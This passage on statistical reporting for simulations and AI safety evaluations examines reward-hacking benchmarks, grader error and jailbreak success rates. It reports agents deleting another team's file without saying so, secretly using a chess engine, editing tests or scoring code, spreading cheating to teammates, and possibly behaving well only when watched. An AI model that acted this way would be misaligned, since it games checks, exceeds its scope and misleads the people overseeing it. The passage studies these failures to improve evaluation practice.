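ODD has become popular, with Google Scholar listing 2,258 citations of the 2006 paper and 1,783 of the 2010 update by November 2019. But the share of agent-based modelling papers that use ODD has grown significantly only in the life sciences, and Grimm and colleagues report little overall change since 2011.

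There is some evidence that the ODD format improves descriptions. Nine of the 29 publications that Schulze and colleagues examined used ODD or its extension for human decisions. Two of the nine descriptions were incomplete, but readers knew where to look for each kind of information. Descriptions in other formats had no consistent structure, and some were so long and disorganised that the reviewers could not tell whether anything was missing. Authors who choose to follow a standard may also be more careful, so the format may not explain all of the improvement.

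There is much less evidence that a standard leads to better analysis. Schulze and colleagues did not compare the sensitivity analyses of authors who used ODD with those of authors who didn't. They note that the only publication to test its model on independent data appeared in an applied ecology journal that requires evidence of realism. A single paper can't establish much, but this one is consistent with the idea that authors report what editors require.

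Health economics is a stronger test of that idea because companies must submit models to get a decision. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises England's health service on which treatments to fund. In *NICE health technology evaluations: the manual* (2022), NICE expects companies to provide a probabilistic sensitivity analysis, which applies Monte Carlo propagation to a treatment's costs and health benefits. The uncertain inputs include a drug's effect and the cost of hospital care. If the treatment is worth its price in 700 of 1,000 draws, the probability that it is cost-effective is 70 percent.

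This is much closer to an exceedance probability than anything the five standards require, but it doesn't show how bad the other 300 draws are. Two treatments could both score 70 percent even if, in those draws, one costs slightly too much for its benefits and the other shortens patients' lives.

Of the 64 medical papers in the survey by Saltelli and colleagues, 25 (39 percent) varied inputs together to estimate the output's uncertainty, nearly twice the share for all subjects. But to find which inputs mattered, 30 papers (47 percent) changed one input at a time, compared with 34 percent for all subjects. Authors in medicine often present the result as a tornado plot, a bar chart of how far the output moves when each assumption changes. They could have learned more by graphing the random draws they had already made. The sample covers all of medicine, not only models submitted to NICE, so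 it cannot show that NICE's requirement caused this pattern. It is plausible, though, that authors adopt the calculation a regulator expects without changing their other habits.

### Complying without learning anything

Authors can also follow a checklist without understanding their model any better. They can report ten runs without considering whether ten is enough, or narrow the input ranges they have to report until the results look reassuring. Saltelli and colleagues, drawing on the economist Edward Leamer, suggest that some modellers avoid thorough methods because an honest analysis may produce an inconveniently wide distribution, such as one in which a project could lead to large gains or large losses.

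Grimm and colleagues, who developed ODD, acknowledge that ODD descriptions are sometimes sloppy because modellers describe what they think the model does instead of what the program does. Complete descriptions usually take five to ten pages, and more than 30 for the most complex models. They often appear in supplements that reviewers may not read carefully. One proposed remedy is to train people to review and certify the descriptions.

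Their main reply is that the writing itself is useful, because modellers who must explain each design decision are more likely to think about the alternatives. Sensitivity analysis has a similar benefit. Saltelli and colleagues say that varying all the inputs together usually reveals errors in the model, since the program has to run on combinations that nobody had tried. A modeller who runs the analysis only because a journal requires it will probably find those errors too.

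This reply is convincing for requirements that force authors to do some work or disclose an awkward result. Grimm and colleagues want authors to list the real patterns they considered essential but their model failed to reproduce. An author who does this honestly can't give the impression that the model fits everything. Similarly, readers may see nothing wrong with "20 runs" in a methods section, but they can tell from "10 percent, with a standard error of 6.7 points" that 20 runs were too few.

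Narrow input ranges are harder to deal with because the resulting error bars can look reasonable. Saltelli and colleagues recommend sensitivity auditing, which examines where the assumed uncertainties came from and whether anyone exaggerated or minimised them. They note that companies facing regulation tend to exaggerate uncertainty to discourage new rules, while regulators tend to minimise it. Sensitivity auditing also uses a checklist, but its seven points cover the modeller's choices and motives as well as the model.

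## AI evaluation reports read against the simulation standards

A company that tests an AI agent also has to decide how much to publish from repeated runs. Gray Swan's benchmark measures reward hacking, in which an agent finds a shortcut that satisfies the scoring system without doing the task properly. Its headline result is a single percentage for each model.

### Gray Swan's cheating benchmark

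*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each model works through 25 scenarios in 11 environments, and that Gray Swan repeats each variant of a scenario five times. An agent counts as cheating if it tampers with the scorer, reaches the goal in a way that defeats its purpose, or crosses a boundary it should have respected. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion.

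The score is the share of runs with cheating, averaged over the 25 scenarios. These are some of the results for the 20 models tested:

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
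| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

These scores are easy to misread. One scenario out of 25 is 4 percent, so Faisal's statement that GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of scenarios cannot be right.

A score of about 4 percent, like Gemini 4 Neon's 8 percent, could mean occasional cheating in every scenario or constant cheating in just one.

Constant cheating in one scenario is plausible. *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined* (Hoang, 2026) describes a test of "your ability" in which GPT-6 Astra played chess against a strong program, with a chess engine available on the same computer. The model used the engine in all 20 runs, winning 19 games and drawing one, and never mentioned it in its final answer. Hoang then added a short file defining "your own ability" as the model's own knowledge and reasoning. In five runs with this file, the model never used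 the engine and lost every game.

Hoang argues that the original instruction was ambiguous, since a model trained to use tools might reasonably count them as part of its ability. Either way, the wording matters for a benchmark. If this were one of 25 scenarios, rewording it could move the average by up to 4 points, which is about Claude Opus 5.5's entire score.

### What the interval can reveal

Faisal gives an interval of 1.2 to 7.8 percent for Claude Opus 5.5 but doesn't say how it was calculated, so readers can't tell whether it contains any information about how the cheating is spread.

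Suppose an agent is run five times in each of the 25 scenarios and cheats in five of the 125 runs. It might cheat once in each of five scenarios, or in all five runs of a single scenario. A tester could calculate a 95 percent interval for the cheating rate in at least three ways. The simplest is to treat the 125 runs as one sample. The other two use resampling, in which a program repeatedly draws new sets of results from the original ones, allowing repeats, and takes the middle 95 percent of the averages. The program can redraw the five runs within each scenario, or redraw whole scenarios.

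| Method | One cheat in each of five scenarios | Five cheats in one scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Treat all runs as one sample | 1.3 to 9.1% | 1.3 to 9.1% |
| Redraw runs within scenarios | 0.8 to 7.2% | 4 to 4% |
| Redraw scenarios | 0.8 to 7.2% | 0 to 12% |

The second agent behaves the same way every time it runs a given scenario, so resampling its runs gives an interval of zero width. Resampling the scenarios gives a wide interval because some of the new sets leave out the bad scenario and others include it three times.

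The published interval looks more like the middle column. If Gray Swan redrew runs or scenarios, Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in more than one scenario. If Gray Swan redrew scenarios, the model must have cheated in at least four, because with only three, about 4 percent of the redrawn sets would contain no cheating and the lower limit would be zero instead of 1.2. But if Gray Swan treated all the runs as one sample, the interval does not distinguish the two agents.

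The score of 4.1 percent can't come from exactly 125 runs, because each cheat would add 0.8 points and the nearest possible scores would be 4.0 and 4.8 percent. Some scenarios must therefore have more than one variant, or some runs must be missing.

Gray Swan also publishes results for each model and environment, according to Faisal, so readers don't have to infer them. Those results are much more informative than the overall average, but each environment contains two or three scenarios on average. A score of 50 percent in an environment with two scenarios could mean that the agent cheats half the time in both, or every time in one and never in the other.

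Results for each scenario would answer that only roughly, because five runs are few. An agent that cheats in 10 percent of its runs in a scenario has a 59 percent chance of completing five runs without cheating. By the same reasoning, Hoang's five runs without the engine are compatible with a true rate as high as 45 percent. Those five runs still show that the definition made a difference, since 20 out of 20 with the original wording implies a rate of at least 86 percent.

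More runs would not show how models behave in situations that the benchmark leaves out. Even if the 25 scenarios were a random sample of the jobs people give to agents, a kind of job that made up 11 percent of the total would have a 5 percent chance of being absent. The scenarios are not a random sample, because Gray Swan's researchers wrote them. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, gave 13 models a different set of tasks, with opportunities to skip checks or work out answers from stray information in the files. Cheating rates ranged from 0 to 13.9 percent. The models were different too, so the results don't contradict Gray Swan's, but a cheating rate applies only to the set of tasks used to measure it.

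The comparison between models is more reliable. No plausible interval would make Gemini 3.8 Flash look as honest as Claude Opus 5.5, but the order of the top models is less certain. If GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8 percent represents one cheat in 125 runs, its interval extends to 4.4 percent, well into the interval for Claude Opus 5.5. Since the models face the same scenarios, Gray Swan could compare them scenario by scenario, as a modeller would compare two epidemic policies using the same inputs. This would separate real differences between models from differences in how tempting the scenarios are.

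### Mistakes by the grader

Somebody or something has to decide whether each run contains cheating, and an interval calculated from repeated runs takes those decisions as correct. If the grader makes mistakes, then

observed rate = true rate × share of cheating caught + (1 − true rate) × false alarm rate

A grader that raises no false alarms but catches only 65 percent of cheating would turn a true rate of 6.3 percent into an observed 4.1 percent. If a grader instead catches all cheating but wrongly flags 0.8 percent of honest runs, an agent that never cheats would get the same score as GPT-6.2 Astra. False alarms therefore matter most for the models with the best scores.

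Detecting cheating in long runs is hard. *Meta AI 推出 HackBench 基准* (杨, 2026) describes a test in which language models had to find the cheating in 169 records of AI agents doing research. A typical record was over a million characters long. Records had an average of 264 commands, and usually only one of them was evidence of cheating. The test used the F1 score, which combines the share of cheating commands that a model finds with the share of its accusations that are correct. The best model, Claude Opus 5, scored 64.88 out of 100, and all but one of the others scored below 53. Locating the exact command is harder than deciding whether a run contains any cheating, so graders in other benchmarks may do better.

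Human graders make mistakes too. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) avoids this problem by planting shortcuts in its tasks, so that a program can detect when an agent takes one. This makes the count much more reliable for the planted shortcuts, but an agent that invents a new way to cheat could still escape notice.

### From the test to real use

Many safety tests ask a language model what it would do in a described situation. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) argue in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* that such answers are poor evidence of how the same model behaves as an agent with tools. In their example, a model learns that it will be replaced and could secretly copy itself. A questionnaire presents these facts in a few short paragraphs and asks for a decision. A real agent would find one email about the new version among others about lunch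 plans, a fire safety policy and office gossip, and would have to notice by itself that it could act.

They identify two assumptions behind the questionnaires: that a model's answers match what it does as an agent, and that its behaviour in the tested situations carries over to others. They concede that their evidence against the first is preliminary. Gray Swan's benchmark needs only the second assumption because its agents carry out tasks.

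Anthropic gives similar warnings about its own audits, in which researchers search for situations that make a model misbehave. It says that how worrying a bad result is depends on whether the situation could arise in real use and whether the model would behave the same way there. It adds that differences between models may partly reflect which setups the researchers happened to find. This weakens claims about which model is safer, as well as claims about how often a model misbehaves. If researchers tune a scenario until one model fails, another model may look safer only because nobody tuned a scenario for it.

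The forecasts in OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.4 reflect actual use more closely because they come from real ChatGPT conversations, but the card gives no uncertainty intervals for them. Reports that do include intervals can still use inputs that don't reflect actual use.

Misuse tests also need to estimate how likely someone is to succeed over repeated attempts. On Gray Swan's test of safeguards against chemical weapons, a single attempt to attack GPT-6.2 Astra has a 1.4 percent chance of success. If attempts were independent, someone who made 50 would have about a 50 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

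But attempts are not independent, as the figures from Gray Swan's November 2026 competition show. The 4,508 participants sent 5.7 million messages, an average of more than 1,200 each, and 2.8 percent of the messages broke through a model's safeguards. If skill and persistence made no difference, nearly everybody would have succeeded at least once, but only 1,179 people did, about one in four. Publishing the number of successful people next to the rate per message took one extra line and shows how unevenly the successes were distributed.

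### What recent guidance asks for

Gray Swan repeats its runs and reports intervals, which is more than most benchmarks do. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks. In 166 (79 percent), the main or only measure was a pass-or-fail rate, typically without a confidence interval. Only 36 distinguished levels of severity, and only 14 of those gave a principled reason for their scale. 72 specified which risks they did not cover.

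Yu and colleagues make ten recommendations. They want testers to list the risks a benchmark leaves out, justify any severity scale, and call a result an observed frequency instead of a probability. They also propose weighting results by how often people make each kind of request:

calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real requests

Their example uses an older model, Claude 3 Haiku, with refusal rates from a benchmark and request shares from WildChat. The last two columns are per 100,000 requests:

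| Category | Refusal rate | Share of real requests | Published frequency | Frequency by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 1 | 1.1 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 7 | 6.9 |
| Violence and extremism | 80.6% | 0.79% | 1,150 | 153 |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 5.93% | 120 | 901 |

The last two published figures don't follow from the formula, and the error changes which category comes first. In the published figures, violence and extremism is almost ten times as frequent as sexual content, but under the formula, sexual content is about six times as frequent. The correction doesn't change the main point, which is that four categories with refusal rates above 80 percent differ by a factor of about 800 once the weights are included.

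Using these weights means assuming that WildChat's volunteers are typical users, which they are not, and that real requests in a category are like the benchmark's, though they may be milder. The formula also doesn't account for severity, so an answered request for erotic fiction counts as much as an answered request for help with an attack.

The same weighting would be useful for agents. Suppose an agent always cheats when it cleans up shared storage and never otherwise. It will cheat in 0.1 percent of jobs at a company where such cleanups make up 0.1 percent of the work, and in 20 percent at a company where they make up 20 percent. To calculate these rates, the companies need results for each scenario, not just an average of 4 percent.

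In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) proposes eight principles for safety research and wants researchers to focus on worst cases instead of averages. Navaie argues that the 0.1 percent of cases a model failed are more informative than a score of 99.9 percent, because a safety claim has to rule out those failures.

Navaie examined ten alignment papers to see current practice. Four reported worst-case results or results under attack. Nine discussed the remaining risks or uncertainties, but a separate audit of eight papers found that researchers almost never quantified them in a structured way. None of the ten mentioned an independent replication or outside audit of its main claim. Navaie concludes that independent checks can't be common, since none out of ten gives a 95 percent interval with an upper limit of 28 percent. That conclusion depends on how typical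 the ten papers are, and Navaie was the only person who assessed them. A larger study with a second assessor is under way.

### Items that add information and items that add length

If nine papers in ten already discuss their limitations in words, asking for more such paragraphs would probably change little. The simulation standards contain some items that would change what a reader believes about rare failures and others that mostly help people rebuild the test:

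| Item | What it adds about rare failures |
|---|---|
| Runs and failures in each scenario | Shows whether failures are concentrated |
| How the interval was calculated | Shows which sources of variation it includes |
| Results for several wordings of a scenario | Shows how easily a rate moves from near 0 to near 100 percent |
| The grader's error rates | Shows whether a score near 1 percent can be trusted |
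| A description of the worst failure in each scenario | Shows severity, which a rate leaves out |
| Full rules of each environment | Little, though it helps others rebuild the test |
| Software versions and hardware | Little, for the same reason |
| A general statement that results may not carry over | Almost nothing |

A tester can report the useful items briefly. For a hypothetical agent with a score of 4 percent, the tester could write, "The agent cheated in 4 of 5 runs when clearing shared storage, 1 of 5 when repairing a failing test, and 0 of 5 in each of the other 23 scenarios. In the worst outcome, it deleted another team's file." A company whose agents never access shared storage would interpret this very differently from one whose agents access it every night.

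The less useful items still have a purpose. For example, outsiders need an environment's full rules to check whether an instruction was as ambiguous as "your ability" in the chess test. But a developer could supply all of these items without telling readers anything more about the worst scenario.

### False precision and cost

Fuller reporting may give a false impression of precision. A table with 25 rates and 25 intervals looks scientific even if nobody knows whether the scenarios resemble real work. A bare "0.8 percent" has the same weakness, but it is harder to see. Writing "1 of 125 runs" is less impressive but more honest, because it shows how many runs the rate is based on.

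The objection is stronger when there are no runs to count. *Dark Speculation* (2025) proposes estimating the risk of AI catastrophes by having one group write detailed stories of how they might happen and insurance underwriters then attach probabilities and costs. The paper acknowledges that this can't remove the deep ambiguity about such events. Printing those probabilities in the same table as measured rates would be misleading. Navaie is similarly careful with aviation's target of less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. The code borrows the principle that severe failures need stronger evidence, but it doesn't borrow the number, because AI researchers lack the accident records and stable conditions that make such a target meaningful.

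Reporting the results for each scenario takes no extra runs, since the tester must already have those results to calculate the average. But narrowing the interval for Claude Opus 5.5 from about 3.3 points either side to 1 point would take about eleven times as many runs. Showing that an agent cheats in less than 5 percent of runs in every one of the 25 scenarios would take at least 59 runs in each, or 1,475 in total, and more if the agent cheated even once. A tester who can add only a limited number of runs could put them into the few scenarios where a failure would do the most damage.

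Investigating a single incident can cost far more than running a benchmark. For its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, studied how OpenAI's agents came to attack Hugging Face. Three researchers worked at OpenAI for six days and used about $400,000 worth of computing credits, which OpenAI provided free. Few organisations could afford that for every model, so an investigation on this scale is a poor standard for routine reports.

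### Helping developers and attackers game the test

If a tester names the worst scenario, a developer can train the model to behave well in that scenario and nowhere else. In the chess experiment, one definition was enough to stop the model from using the engine, which suggests how narrow such a fix could be. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they don't end up in training data.

A tester can keep the prompts secret and still publish counts under general labels such as "clearing shared storage". Even a label gives the developer a hint, so the tester could also keep some scenarios entirely secret and compare the two groups. If a new version improves on the labeled scenarios but not on the secret ones, the developer has probably trained for the test. This check works well for a model that cheats half the time but is weak for one that cheats 4 percent of the time. With 12 secret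 scenarios run five times each, the second model would show no cheating about one time in eleven, even if it had not changed.

Secret tests have loopholes too. METR tried out its tasks on people and AI agents to make the tasks hard to cheat on. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes how models still edited the tests or the scoring code to get higher scores. NIST, the US standards institute, also warns evaluators that models may have learned during training to exploit loopholes. Outsiders who read records of the runs may spot a loophole that the test's designers missed, which is a reason to publish at least a sample of them.

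Keeping information from attackers is a better reason for secrecy than keeping it from developers. A detailed account of which request gets a model to help with a chemical weapon is useful to people who want to make one. A tester can keep the successful attacks private and still publish the number of successes per attacker and per attempt, along with the grader's error rates, because those figures are not useful to them.

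### Confidentiality and the case for public evidence

*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) makes the broadest case for publishing more. Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's Hugging Face investigation, is concerned with the risk that people lose control of AI systems. Cotra thinks it is too early to concentrate on auditing companies' safety claims, because the claims are too vague to confirm or refute. Cotra argues that the field lacks concrete evidence, and that investigators should publish as much of it as they can so that other scientists can reach their own conclusions instead of trusting a verdict.

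Cotra expects three benefits. Companies could learn from each other's methods, which they find hard to share privately for legal and social reasons. Scientists outside the companies, who have less to gain from moving fast, could help set standards. Readers could judge the evaluators, which would make it harder for a company to get away with hiring a friendly one.

The argument is mainly about investigations, but its third benefit also applies to benchmark scores. A reader who sees only "4.1 percent" has to trust that the scenarios were sensible, the grader was accurate and the average was a fair summary. With the counts and a few complete records, the reader can disagree with Gray Swan about any of these.

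Companies have legitimate secrets, and Cotra accepts that redactions and limited staff make complete openness impossible. METR's report on the Hugging Face attack includes a section on methods but not its prompts or code. It does include a statement at the front that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. Any evaluation report could include a similar statement with almost no effort.

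Such a statement covers only what the investigators saw. OpenAI chose the dates that METR could examine, and METR's second report noted that the data were incomplete. OpenAI then invited the team back and supplied fuller records. Because METR had described the gap, OpenAI could fill it, and readers can follow how the evidence improved. Navaie's code addresses the same problem more formally, with four levels of disclosure that account for commercial secrets and dangerous information.

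### Failures without a stable rate

The most serious objection is that some misbehaviour has no stable rate to report. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. The agents could see a shared record of their teammates' work. When the record was empty and the agents knew that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 percent cheated. Among those who saw that a teammate had cheated and got away with it, 94 percent cheated. When an AI reviewer had rejected a teammate's cheat, 34 percent still cheated.

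The habit also carried over to new work. Of the agents that had earlier seen a cheat accepted, 70 percent cheated again on a new problem with an empty record, compared with 32 percent of those that had earlier seen an empty record.

In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others. At those rates, the overall cheating rate would be about 6 percent if a tenth of the agents had a cheating neighbour and about 40 percent if nine tenths did. The model's overall rate therefore depends on the network, and an average of the two figures would not describe either network.

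This is a good argument against publishing a single rate, but not against publishing the distribution. Vaid's 33 and 94 percent are useful because they are reported separately, each under stated conditions. A company that lets agents read each other's work can see which figure is relevant and might remove rejected cheats from the shared record. A few early cheats can change the outcome for the whole group, just as a harmful video that catches on early can change the outcome of a run of the imagined video platform. Testers of agent teams therefore need to repeat the entire group's run and report how the results vary.

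Conditions are harder to state if a model misbehaves only when it believes nobody is checking. It could then show no misbehavior in any of the 25 scenarios, and neither more runs nor better intervals would reveal the problem. Honest models pass tests too, so Navaie goes too far in suggesting that a pass may itself be evidence of deception. It is such evidence only if deceptive models pass more often than honest ones, and if both nearly always pass, the result hardly changes the odds. Evidence about a model that hides its misbehavior has to come from records of its behavior when it had no reason to think it was being tested.
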